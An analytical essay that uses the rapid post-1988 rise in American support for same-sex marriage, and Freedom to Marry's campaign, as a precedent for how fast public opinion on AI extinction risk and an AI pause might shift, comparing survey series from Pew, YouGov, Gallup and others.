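# Same-sex marriage as a precedent for fast change in opinion on AI risk

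## How American opinion on same-sex marriage changed

In 1988, about one in nine American adults favored same-sex marriage. Support passed half in the early 2010s, and in 2015 the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal in every state. Some campaigners for an AI pause, meaning a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems until their makers can show that they are safe, treat this history as a precedent. They argue that opinion could change as quickly on AI risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction.

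In *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026), Holly Elmore, who organizes the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls that almost no older adult around her supported gay marriage in 2000. The Overton window is the range of ideas that a society treats as acceptable to propose. Elmore argues that once the window has moved, most people forget that they ever thought otherwise, and so underestimate how much opinion can change on the next issue. But she is remembering one church and her parents' friends. "Unthinkable" describes national opinion in 1988 better than in 2000, when a January Gallup poll put support at 34%.

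The marriage polls show which side people took but little about salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. A large majority can support a position on an issue that has very little salience.

### The two long poll series

The General Social Survey (GSS) is a survey of US adults that repeats the same questions over decades. In 1988 it first included the statement "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another", with five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In *Moving a Mountain*, the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld (2017) counted the two "agree" answers as support and found that support rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016.

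Those two numbers come from slightly different questions. Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, reported that the survey dropped the word "should" from 2006 to 2018, apparently by accident. Interviewers in those years asked whether same-sex couples "have the right to marry", which after 2015 was partly a question about what the law is. The original wording was used only in 1988, 2004, 2021 and 2022, and support rose from 11.8% to 67.5% across those surveys. The last two are not perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, because the pandemic moved the survey from face-to-face interviews to web and phone. Correcting for the wording makes the rise a little slower, but it is still very large.

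Gallup's first poll on same-sex marriage, in March 1996, found that 27% of Americans favored legal recognition. *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (Gallup, 2025) reports that support reached 42% in 2004, a majority for the first time in 2011, and a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023. Support sometimes fell between polls. Tables from Gallup (2023) show drops from 46% to 40% between 2007 and 2008 and from 53% to 48% within 2011.

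Gallup changed its wording too. In May 2006 it asked half the sample the old version and half the new, and found 39% and 42% support respectively, a gap small enough to be noise. On the new wording alone, support rose from 42% in 2006 to 71% in 2022. Question order may matter more than wording. Gallup separately lists polls that asked no other gay rights question before the one on marriage. In that list, support was 32% in July 2004, two months after the main series showed 42%. That difference is as large as several years of real change, so levels from different pollsters should not be treated as one trend.

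### Why the change was too fast for generations alone

Cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger ones reach adulthood, can shift average opinion even if nobody changes their mind. It certainly helped raise support for same-sex marriage. *Public Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* (2011), from NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, found that 64% of people under 30 supported same-sex marriage in 2010, compared with 27% of those aged 70 and over.

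But by a rough calculation, generational replacement can explain less than half of the rise. If 2% of the adult population turned over each year, which is a generous estimate, and everyone leaving had the views of the over-70s and everyone arriving had the views of the under-30s, average support would rise by 0.02 × 37, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. The actual rise was more than twice that. Replacement would have added even less in the early years, because the age gap was much narrower in 1988, when hardly anyone of any age was in favor.

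*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) properly separates change within cohorts from change due to cohort replacement, though it uses a different GSS question, asked since 1973, about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The paper estimates how the chance of answering "not wrong at all" varied with a person's birth year and with the survey year. Multiplying the survey-year effect by the length of a period gives the change within cohorts, and multiplying the birth-year effect by the shift in the population's average birth year gives the change due to replacement.

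From 1973 to 1991, cohort replacement added 4.8 points to acceptance, but people growing less accepting took away 4.6. Change within cohorts then added 9.6 points from 1991 to 2002, or 57% of that period's shift, and 21.0 points from 2002 to 2018, or 79%. This method cannot fully separate the effect of the times from the effect of aging. However, Rosenfeld's plot of the same question shows the views of Americans aged around 60, 40 and 20 all turning in the same direction around 1992, which aging does not explain. For marriage itself, Rosenfeld cites an estimate by the sociologist Dawn Baunach that cohort replacement accounts for less than half of the change.

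The political scientist Ryan Burge makes a simpler case that people were changing their minds. GSS surveys are two years apart, so the 18-to-35 group in one is mostly the same generation as in the next, and support in that group kept rising from survey to survey. This is the part of the precedent most useful to advocates of an AI pause, because opinion can shift this way without a new generation of voters.

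### How unusual it was

To see how often opinion changes like this, Rosenfeld took all 483 attitude questions that the General Social Survey had asked at least three times over at least ten years, and reduced the answers to approve or disapprove. He measured the extent of change as the gap between the first and last readings, and the rate as the slope of a straight line fitted through all the years, ignoring its direction.

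Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 percentage points a year, or 1.67 after Rosenfeld corrected for a wording error. The average attitude in the data moved 0.34 points a year, and 95% of attitudes moved less than 0.97. A ten-point shift takes about 29 years at the average rate, but took less than six for same-sex marriage. Its total gain of more than 47 points was the largest in the data. Opinion on abortion was closer to the usual pattern. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to a legal abortion, and 43.9% thought so in 2016.

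Rosenfeld concludes that same-sex marriage belongs to a small set of outliers in how much and how fast opinion changed, but he does not insist that it ranks first, because the ranking depends on the researcher's choices. If the marijuana series starts in 1988, like the marriage series, support for legalization rose very slightly faster on one of his measures (0.068 against 0.066 a year on a log-odds scale), though its total gain was smaller. Attitudes to interracial marriage changed more than attitudes to same-sex marriage if one excludes people who answered "neither favor nor oppose", a large group on those questions. In a second survey, the American National Election Studies, some attitudes on civil rights changed faster over shorter periods.

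His method also screens out two kinds of fast change that are relevant to AI. The first is change that reverses. The share of Americans naming civil rights or race as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% within 1963, and was back below 20% by 1965. This measure of salience moved far faster in both directions than any opinion in the GSS. The second is change in opinion about something that is itself changing. Between 1964 and 1972, the share who thought the United States should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5% to 56.9%, while the war went badly. AI is also changing, so same-sex marriage may not be the best comparison for it. The marriage series was also picked from among the fastest changes in opinion, whereas the typical attitude barely moves in a decade.

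### Where leaders led and where they followed

Elite cues are signals from politicians, experts and other leaders that people use to form opinions on matters they do not know first-hand. If these cues caused the change in opinion, leaders should have changed their positions before the public did. The table shows Gallup's main polling series alongside the events.

| Gallup poll | Support | Events around it |
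| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1996 | 27% | Defense of Marriage Act becomes law in September |
| May 2004 | 42% | Massachusetts marriages begin later that month |
| May 2008 | 40% | California voters ban same-sex marriage in November |
| May 2011 | 53% | First majority in the series |
| May 2012 | 50% | President Obama announces support days later |
| May 2013 | 53% | Senator Portman's switch in March, *Windsor* in June |
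| May 2015 | 60% | *Obergefell* in June |

The strongest evidence that leaders changed opinion comes from the early 1990s. The share of Americans who told the GSS that gay sex was "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993, after attitudes had hardened for nearly two decades. Between the two surveys, Bill Clinton ran for president, promised to end the ban on gay people in the military, and spoke in his nomination speech of gay people as part of a common America. Rosenfeld describes elite opinion until then as uniformly antigay, so even a promise was a new signal. He admits that the timing is suggestive but not proof, and he gives equal weight to gay people coming out to friends and family. The survey question was also about sex rather than marriage, which the GSS did not ask about between 1988 and 2004.

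In 1996 Clinton gave the opposite cue on marriage when he signed the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred federal recognition of same-sex marriages. Eskridge recounts that a trial court in Hawaii found the state had no reasonable justification for excluding same-sex couples from marriage, but voters amended the state constitution before the state's supreme court could confirm the ruling.

Judges in Massachusetts ordered the state to allow same-sex marriage in 2003, before most Americans supported it, and the first weddings followed in 2004. In Gallup's separate list of polls, national support fell from 39% in June 2003 to 31% that December, though about half of the fall came before the Massachusetts ruling. Voters in many states then banned same-sex marriage. Texans approved their ban in 2005 with 76% of the vote, and by 2008 supporters of same-sex marriage had lost nearly three dozen state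 referendums in a row.

National politicians mostly avoided supporting same-sex marriage. John Kerry, the Democratic nominee in 2004, favored civil unions instead, and Obama opposed same-sex marriage when he took office in 2009. Gallup first found majority public support a year before any sitting president endorsed same-sex marriage. Obama's endorsement in May 2012 was followed by little change in Gallup's figures, which showed 50% support just before it and 53% both that November and the following May. Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, changed his position in March 2013 and said that having a gay son had led him to rethink. Baunach told Michigan Public (2013) that month that opinion had been changing faster since 2008, which would put the acceleration before both men's announcements. Supporters, including the campaign group Freedom to Marry, had also won four state ballot measures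 in November 2012.

The Supreme Court acted later still, striking down part of the Defense of Marriage Act in *United States v. Windsor* in 2013 and legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015. Gallup found 60% support the month before *Obergefell* and 58% the month after. That majority made the ruling easier to accept but did not guarantee it. The decision was 5 to 4, and Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote it, had his seat only because the Senate rejected Ronald Reagan's first choice, Robert Bork, in 1987. Rosenfeld thinks Bork would likely have voted the other way.

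### The decline since 2022

Support has since fallen from 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) notes that the poll reached 1,001 adults and has a margin of error of 4 points. A drop in any one year could therefore be chance, but three in a row (69%, 68%, 65%) are harder to dismiss, and the share calling gay relations morally acceptable has fallen as well.

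Most of the drop is among Republicans, whose support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026. Democrats have stayed at 87%. Support among independents was 67%, nine points lower than in 2025, which may reflect a bad sample or the start of a real decline. Gallup links the change to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programs. If that is right, elite cues may have done more to reduce Republican support than they did to increase public support after 2008.

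PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* found that 67% of Americans and 50% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage in 2024. PRRI's 2025 survey of more than 22,000 people found 65% and 49%, according to PinkNews' *72% of Americans support LGBTQ+ rights and protections* (2026). Both PRRI's and Gallup's surveys show national support slipping, but only Gallup's show a collapse among Republicans. *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* (Cox, Grace and Shields, 2026) calls the wider shift a "recalibration". It reports that the share of Americans who think the country needs to do more for gay equality fell from half in 2020 to 39% in 2025, perhaps because many felt the main fight was over.

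Same-sex marriage has so far remained legal nationwide. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a request to overturn *Obergefell*. Lawmakers in at least 11 states have introduced measures calling for a ban, but most of those measures have stalled.

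## Freedom to Marry's campaign and how much it explains

More than half of the rise in support for same-sex marriage came from people changing their minds. Freedom to Marry, which the lawyer Evan Wolfson founded and led, usually gets credit for persuading them. It had a public plan, a tested message and, in its last years, plenty of money. But support was rising before the group existed, so the eventual victory does not show how much of the change the group caused.

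### The plan and its three tracks

Wolfson argued for a constitutional right to same-sex marriage in his 1983 thesis at Harvard Law School, when no state or country recognized same-sex couples. Courts had already rejected the idea, and in 1972 the Supreme Court had summarily dismissed a Minnesota couple's case. Wolfson says in *"Love is Love" and Other Stories*, an interview about the campaign, that the movement won in 2015 with the same arguments that had failed in the 1970s. He concluded that the movement had to change how the public saw gay people before it went back to the Court.

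He was co-counsel in Hawaii in the 1990s, when same-sex couples won at trial and then lost to a constitutional amendment. He also learned from this that a court victory achieved little if voters would not let it stand. In 2001 the Evelyn and Walter Haas Jr. Fund, a foundation, gave him $2.5 million to start a group that would work only on marriage. Freedom to Marry launched in 2003 and stayed small for years. Its annual revenue was between $1.2 million and $1.5 million until 2009, according to *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis 2018), a case study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

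After the state bans of 2004, some gay rights groups wanted to slow down. More than a dozen leaders, including Wolfson, responded with a strategy paper in 2005. They imagined going to the Supreme Court once ten states had same-sex marriage, ten had civil unions or something close, ten had weaker protections, and opinion had really shifted in the other twenty. Every major gay rights group signed the paper, and Freedom to Marry's own history of the campaign credits it with ending most of the talk of retreat.

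From 2009 Freedom to Marry called its strategy the Roadmap to Victory. The strategy's three tracks were to win same-sex marriage in a critical mass of states, build a national majority for it, and end federal discrimination against married same-sex couples. All three were meant to get the Supreme Court to rule for same-sex marriage nationwide.

Freedom to Marry's *The Roadmap to Victory* explains how each track would help the others. A win in one state would show people elsewhere that same-sex couples could marry without hurting anyone, which would raise public support. Higher support would make it safer for legislators and judges to act, and it might also make up for having won fewer states before the issue reached the Supreme Court. When the Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, 34 states had already ended theirs, but about 70% of Americans still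 opposed such marriages. Freedom to Marry feared that it would reach the Court with fewer than 34 states, so it wanted much higher public support than interracial marriage had in 1967.

The campaign's federal work also depended on the states. The Defense of Marriage Act denied married same-sex couples more than 1,100 federal protections, so each new state that let them marry added couples who could show in court that the law had harmed them. Wolfson's team also expected the Supreme Court justices to find it easier to strike down this law first and rule on the right to marry later.

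Events followed that order. By the time of the *Windsor* ruling in June 2013, twelve states had legalized same-sex marriage, close to the ten in the 2005 paper. Within months, couples were challenging every remaining ban. *Marriage Equality's Lessons for Social Movements and Constitutional Change* (Eskridge, 2021) counts 35 states with same-sex marriage by January 2015. Five legalized it through state courts, eleven through legislation or a popular vote, and nineteen through federal court orders from June 2013 onward. Federal judges therefore accounted for more than half of the critical mass of states, mostly after *Windsor*. With its goal met, Freedom to Marry held a "going out of business" party in July 2015 and closed in 2016.

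### The change of message

Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, passed with 52% of the vote, although early polls had shown little support for it. A year later, Maine's voters repealed their state's new same-sex marriage law. Wolfson believed that a slight majority in both states supported same-sex marriage, but that opponents could win over enough of those voters to prevail, especially with ads about harm to children.

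In 2010 Freedom to Marry set out to learn what would keep these voters' support. Thalia Zepatos, its director of public engagement, and the pollster Lisa Grove reviewed more than 85 data sets from state campaigns. The most useful result came from an Oregon poll, in which 74% of voters said "couples like me" get married for love and commitment. Only 37% gave that reason for same-sex couples, while 42% said rights and benefits and 22% had no answer. Supporters had probably encouraged the belief that same-sex couples marry for rights and benefits by talking so much about taxes, inheritance and hospital visits.

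The new message was that same-sex couples wanted to marry for the same reasons as everyone else. The campaign looked for unexpected people to deliver it, such as grandparents, clergy, veterans and Republicans, and asked them to describe how they had changed their minds. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Wolfson and his colleague Kevin Nix wrote that heterosexual supporters like these gave undecided people permission to "evolve" at their own pace. The ad that Eskridge found most compelling featured John Kriesel, a Republican legislator and combat veteran in Minnesota. Kriesel could not accept that a gay soldier from the state who had died in combat had no right to marry.

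President Obama's endorsement in May 2012 fit the same template. Wolfson had urged the White House to have Obama talk about a personal change of mind, and Obama spoke about gay couples his family knew and his daughters' friends who had gay parents.

Wolfson rejects the common account in which talk of rights failed and talk of love won. He says a mixture of messages raised support from 27% in 1996 to about 53% in 2010, and the love message then reached people whom the mixture had not, raising support to 63% by 2015. By his figures, support rose about 1.9 points a year before the change in message and 2 points a year after it. Those figures come from different polls, but in Gallup's series alone, support rose roughly 1.75 points a year both from 1996 to 2011 and from 2011 to 2015. The national trend therefore doesn't show that the new message made support grow faster. Wolfson could plausibly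 reply that the remaining people were harder to persuade, so keeping up the pace was an achievement, but national polls cannot confirm this.

*How to win a culture war from behind* (Jain, 2026) cites a broader explanation from the political scientist Deva Woodly, who argues that activists "altered the public meaning of the problem", so that people came to think of it as "marriage equality" rather than "same-sex marriage". In Jain's reading, the debate moved from whether homosexuality was wrong to whether the government should treat people unequally.

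This does not fit neatly with the Oregon research, which suggested that undecided voters found the equal-treatment argument too abstract. Eskridge, admitting to some overstatement, says the movement lost at the polls under the label "marriage equality" and won once it switched to "freedom to marry". Fairness may have persuaded one group and love or freedom another. But well-informed observers disagree about which words worked, so it is hard to believe that any one phrase was decisive.

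Other critics think the campaign won by asking for too little. An essay in IPS Journal, first published in *The New York Times*, argues that American activists mostly did not defend the morality of gay relationships, which left LGBT people open to later attacks. In Spain, activists demanded full citizenship and presented marriage as redress for a history of persecution. The essay concedes that Spain was also reckoning with the Franco dictatorship, which gave that argument a force it might not have had in the United States.

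Wolfson partly agrees about the earlier campaigns. He recalls that some strategists in the 2000s wanted to talk about fairness without mentioning gay people, or about marriage without mentioning children. But he chose marriage as a goal because he thought its language of love and family would change how heterosexuals saw gay people in general. Moral acceptance of gay sex rose alongside support for same-sex marriage, which counts against the idea that Americans accepted same-sex marriage without rethinking their views on gay sex. No one knows whether a bolder campaign would have prevented the recent backlash.

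### Maine, from defeat to victory

Of the four states that voted on same-sex marriage in November 2012, Maine best shows what the campaign changed. Supporters there had lost in November 2009, when polling put them at 47%. For the 2012 vote, they started early. Donald Sussman, a local philanthropist, committed money soon enough to convince national groups by the end of 2010 that there would be a serious contest. The Civil Marriage Collaborative, a pool of foundations, spent $1.6 million in the state, nearly half of it on work in 2010 and early 2011, before any ballot campaign existed.

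Advocates spent this early money on focus groups, online tests of videos and field trials. They learned which themes worked with which voters, and prepared replies to the attacks they expected. By June 2011 support had risen to 53%. In 2012 the groups doing public education, which could take tax-deductible donations, handed over to a political campaign that asked people for their votes. Early fundraising let that campaign buy television time at lower rates and set the terms of the debate. When opponents ran a negative ad, the campaign could answer within minutes with material it had already tested. Maine approved same-sex marriage by about 53% to 47%.

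The Collaborative commissioned an evaluation of its spending in the four states. The evaluators considered their strongest evidence to be Maine, where support rose by six points while public education was the only organized work under way. But they acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of public education from everything else that was happening.

Maine's result looks weaker against the national trend. Polling averages that Eskridge cites show support across the country growing by about 2 points a year, which would account for all six points that Maine gained in the three years between its two votes. The campaign may still have made the gain come sooner, since Maine had already gained all six points by June 2011. It may also have kept support from falling under attack, as it had in 2009, and that could have been enough to decide such a close race.

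### Whether the campaign started the trend or sped it up

Freedom to Marry's Roadmap cannot explain where the trend came from, although the organization calls it the strategy "responsible for the movement's long climb to success" and measures that climb from 1996. Opinion on gay rights changed direction in every generation around 1992, about a decade before the organization existed and before Hawaii's court had ruled on marriage. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls also rose eight points between 1996 and 1999, before the organization existed.

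Gay people coming out is a better candidate for the original cause. According to contact theory, knowing members of a group personally reduces prejudice against it. Rosenfeld used *Newsweek* polls to show that the share of Americans with a gay friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67.0% in 2008. He estimated that having one would raise a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage from, say, 35% to 53%, after allowing for party, region, generation and other differences. This is a correlation, and gay people may have come out first to those who were already sympathetic. But the share with a gay friend or acquaintance passed half around 1995, about 17 years before support for same-sex marriage did in the GSS, so the order of events is consistent with coming out being the cause.

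Money does not explain the trend either, because opinion moved for nearly two decades against the side that had more of it. Rosenfeld found that the main national groups opposing gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of the main groups supporting them in the early 1990s, and still about three times as much in 2010. His totals include all the revenue of organizations such as Focus on the Family, which also worked on other issues.

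Freedom to Marry raised nearly $60 million between 2001 and 2015, more than three-quarters of it from 2011 onward. Wolfson has estimated that private donors gave the whole marriage movement about $120 million. Larger figures, such as the $784 million that the top 100 foundations gave from 2010 to 2015, cover every kind of LGBT cause.

There is better evidence that campaigning sped up a trend already under way. Before Proposition 8, advocates tested a wedding-themed ad in Santa Barbara County. After a week, support there had risen by eleven points, while it stayed flat in a comparison county. Santa Barbara later became the only county in Southern California to reject the ban. But an effect that large from one pair of counties is suspect. For Washington State in 2012, the campaign itself estimated that nearly $1.5 million of public education produced a gain of one to three points. That estimate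 is more believable, and it is smaller than the final margin of more than seven points.

Soskis reaches a similar view from the published histories. A national poll had found majority support in August 2010, before the new message was heavily promoted, and he concludes that the message "tapped into and amplified" a friendlier climate but "did not create it". He also thinks the movement would probably not have won so quickly without its donors, though he leaves open whether it would eventually have won without them.

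Eskridge gives the organizations a lot of credit but prefers what he calls a simpler story, in which one state's victory spread outward. Once Massachusetts began issuing licenses in 2004, people could see that nothing bad had happened. Opponents had predicted that marriage would collapse, but the state's marriage rate was 5.6 per 1,000 people in 2003 and 5.5 in 2011, while the national rate fell from 7.7 to 6.8. In Eskridge's averages, support then rose every year, even as most states voted for bans, though Gallup's series shows no net gain between 2004 and 2008. If Eskridge is right, much of the credit belongs to the lawyers who won the Massachusetts case and the local coalition that fought off attempts to repeal it until 2007. Freedom to Marry helped mobilize national support for that defense but was still very small.

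### Turning support into law

The strongest argument that the campaign mattered is that it turned opinion into legislation and votes. New York's senate rejected same-sex marriage in 2009. Supporters then helped unseat three senators who had voted no, hired Republican consultants and organized constituents to contact their representatives. In June 2011 the senate passed the bill with four Republican votes, and several senators said hearing from so many supportive constituents had changed their vote. Public opinion was also moving, but it probably would not have changed the result in two years without the organizing.

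The ballot victories of 2012, which ended the long run of defeats, support the same conclusion. Supporters of same-sex marriage in the four states raised nearly $42 million, including more than $5 million from Freedom to Marry, while their opponents raised about $11 million. This reversed the national imbalance that Rosenfeld describes. Money alone was not enough, since the campaign against Proposition 8 had raised over $44 million to the other side's $39 million and still lost. Wolfson blames the timing, because $28 million of the losing campaign's money arrived in the last few weeks.

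The Maryland campaign fits poorly with Freedom to Marry's account. It did not meet the organization's benchmarks for funding, so it received advice but no money, and it still won. Another national group paid for much of the work, the governor campaigned hard, and Obama's endorsement seems to have persuaded many Black voters.

The court cases followed the plan even less closely. The ACLU and Lambda Legal, the leading gay rights law group, both turned down the couples who brought the Hawaii case. When Edie Windsor looked for help in 2009 with what became the *Windsor* case, leading gay rights organizations said it was the wrong time. That same year, nine major groups publicly opposed a federal lawsuit against Proposition 8 because they feared a premature loss would set the movement back. In an October 2012 talk, *Where Perry Fits in the National Strategy*, Wolfson described that suit as an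 attempt to accelerate the last stage of the strategy. The suit restored same-sex marriage in California but did not produce a national ruling, so neither its supporters nor its opponents were clearly wrong.

Even so, by the time the outsiders' cases reached the Supreme Court, a growing number of states allowed same-sex marriage and a national majority supported it. Justice Kennedy's opinion in *Obergefell* cited the years of referendums, legislative debates and grassroots campaigns as evidence that the country had deliberated enough. A majority in the polls would not have been enough by itself. Soskis notes that gun control had almost as much support in 2015 but had made no comparable progress in law.

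## The case that opinion on AI risk could move as fast

Elmore's case for the comparison is mostly about memory. She thinks most people absorb their sense of what is acceptable from the culture around them rather than working it out from first principles. They remember where they stand relative to that culture, something like "I'm kinder than average". When they later try to recall their views of gay couples in 2000, they apply that self-image to today's standards and conclude that they were on the right side all along.

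Elmore thinks this forgetting is partly good, because it settles a question. But it also makes the next cause seem uniquely hopeless. She predicts that pausing AI will probably "feel impossible until it feels inevitable".

If she is right about memory, people should distrust their sense that an AI pause is politically impossible, but that doesn't give them a reason to expect one. Many causes that looked hopeless stayed hopeless, and people forget those too. The argument therefore needs evidence that opinion on AI is changing.

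In 2023 Elmore urged people working on AI safety to take up public advocacy, citing the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and the temperance movement that brought Prohibition. Those cases show that advocacy can win, but they are poor evidence that it wins quickly, since American women campaigned for the vote for about seventy years. Same-sex marriage supports the stronger claim that a country can reverse itself within the memory of most of its adults.

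Other AI activists don't seem to make the marriage comparison often. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an organizer at PauseAI US draws lessons from the climate movement, and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, chooses British abolitionism because it changed the public's mind "very quickly". But the main abolition committee was founded in 1787, the act that ended the slave trade came twenty years later, and abolishing slavery itself took about three decades more. Transformer points out that this would be too slow for anyone who expects AI to match human abilities soon.

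### Elmore's evidence since 2023

Elmore says that when she began organizing PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible. They thought voters did not care enough about AI and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. She lists several developments that she thinks have since proved them wrong. Her facts are mostly correct, but some are weaker evidence than she suggests.

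She writes that Americans now rank AI danger as more important than abortion or guns. She gives no source, but she probably had in mind a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. Gizmodo reported that the survey found AI had overtaken guns, abortion and climate change in importance for most voters. The firm's slides, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), show that AI had risen more than any other issue in a year but still ranked 29th out of 39. The ranking is for AI in general rather than its dangers, and the slides are mostly about jobs and the cost of living. In June 2026, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters for the two biggest issues facing the country. More voters named AI (4%) than abortion (2%), but 46% named the cost of living.

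Elmore also quotes Mitt Romney, the former senator and Republican presidential nominee, calling extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". But Romney had already expressed fear of AI in 2023, as KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing* reported, so this is not a change of mind. The AI bill he later sponsored, which Elmore praises, dealt with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. He may now be willing to say more in public than he was then, which would still be a shift in the Overton window. But he made the statement Elmore quotes after leaving the Senate, when he no longer risked losing voters.

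A better example came after Elmore's essay. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

Elmore addresses whether governments can stop AI at all by pointing to the case of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued it had no choice but to disable the models for every user.

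The order restricted who could use the models but did not halt development, though Elmore calls it "a partial pause". The government cited national security and did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department withdrew it on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The episode shows that the federal government can take leading models offline almost overnight.

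Her last example is the former White House AI czar, David Sacks, who had wanted to "let the private sector cook". In June he shared a passage from a *New York Times* op-ed arguing that AI development should stop immediately if AI executives' dire warnings are true, and added "Yes". Elmore reads this as a change of heart. It could be one, but someone who thinks the warnings are hype could also agree with that argument.

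### What the repeated polls show

General worry about AI, fear of extinction, support for a pause and salience have behaved quite differently since 2023.

General worry about AI jumped once, in the first months after ChatGPT came out. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Many of the newly concerned had probably been equally excited and concerned before, because the share who felt that way fell by ten points while the share who were more excited fell by five.

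Fear of extinction started high. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. YouGov (2023) got 43% that November. Concern fell to its lowest point, 36%, in a late 2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs. Among people in that poll who said they knew a great deal about AI, the figure was 49%, so the fear doesn't seem limited to the uninformed. Concern rose back to 43% by June 2025, according to YouGov (2025), and YouGov (2026) found 45% the next spring. The later polls had only about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, but even allowing for that, there is no sign of a lasting rise.

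Worry about jobs has clearly grown. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose 14 points in under a year. On Gallup's (2026) broader question of whether AI does more harm than good, the share answering "more harm" fell and then returned to where it began.

| Question | Pollster | Readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
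| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (spring 2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (spring 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |

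Opinion may have moved again since the spring, but YouGov would have to repeat its own question to show whether it has. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covered another high result. These polls asked different questions from YouGov's, so the gap between the results isn't evidence of a trend.

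Support for a pause also started high, but no good series of polls tracks it. In 2023 Elmore cited YouGov polls with 58% to 61% in favor, depending on the framing, and a replication by the research group Rethink Priorities that found 51%. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. This can't establish that support rose, because the Institute campaigns for a pause and its survey used different wording from the earlier polls.

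Softer proposals also poll well. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that 64% of adults chose "too fast" in an October poll and 27% chose "about right". *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. Some people who tell pollsters they support a pause may mean a slowdown.

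AI risk is weakest on salience. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Campaigners would need a different message depending on whether these people don't quite believe what they told the pollster or believe it but see nothing that politics can do about it.

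### Comparing the speed with the deadline

If opinion on AI risk moved at Rosenfeld's rate for same-sex marriage, 1.76 points a year, it would shift about 5 points in three years and take more than 11 years to shift 20 points.

Whether opinion on AI has moved faster than opinion on same-sex marriage depends on the period measured. Between December 2022 and August 2023, Pew's measure of concern about AI rose by about 22 points a year, more than twelve times as fast as support for same-sex marriage. From its first reading in 2021 to June 2026, Pew's measure rose 3.2 points a year, nearly twice as fast as support for same-sex marriage, but its net change since the summer of 2023 is zero. YouGov's figure on extinction is down one point over three years, though up nine from its low. Opinion on AI can therefore move as fast as Elmore hopes, but so far it has done so in a single burst, while support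 for same-sex marriage rose, with interruptions, for about three decades.

The bigger problem is that even opinion moving as fast as it did on same-sex marriage may be too slow for campaigners who cite that precedent and share Paul Christiano's timeline. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. If concern about extinction grew from YouGov's latest figure as fast as support for same-sex marriage did, it would be only about 50% after those three years.

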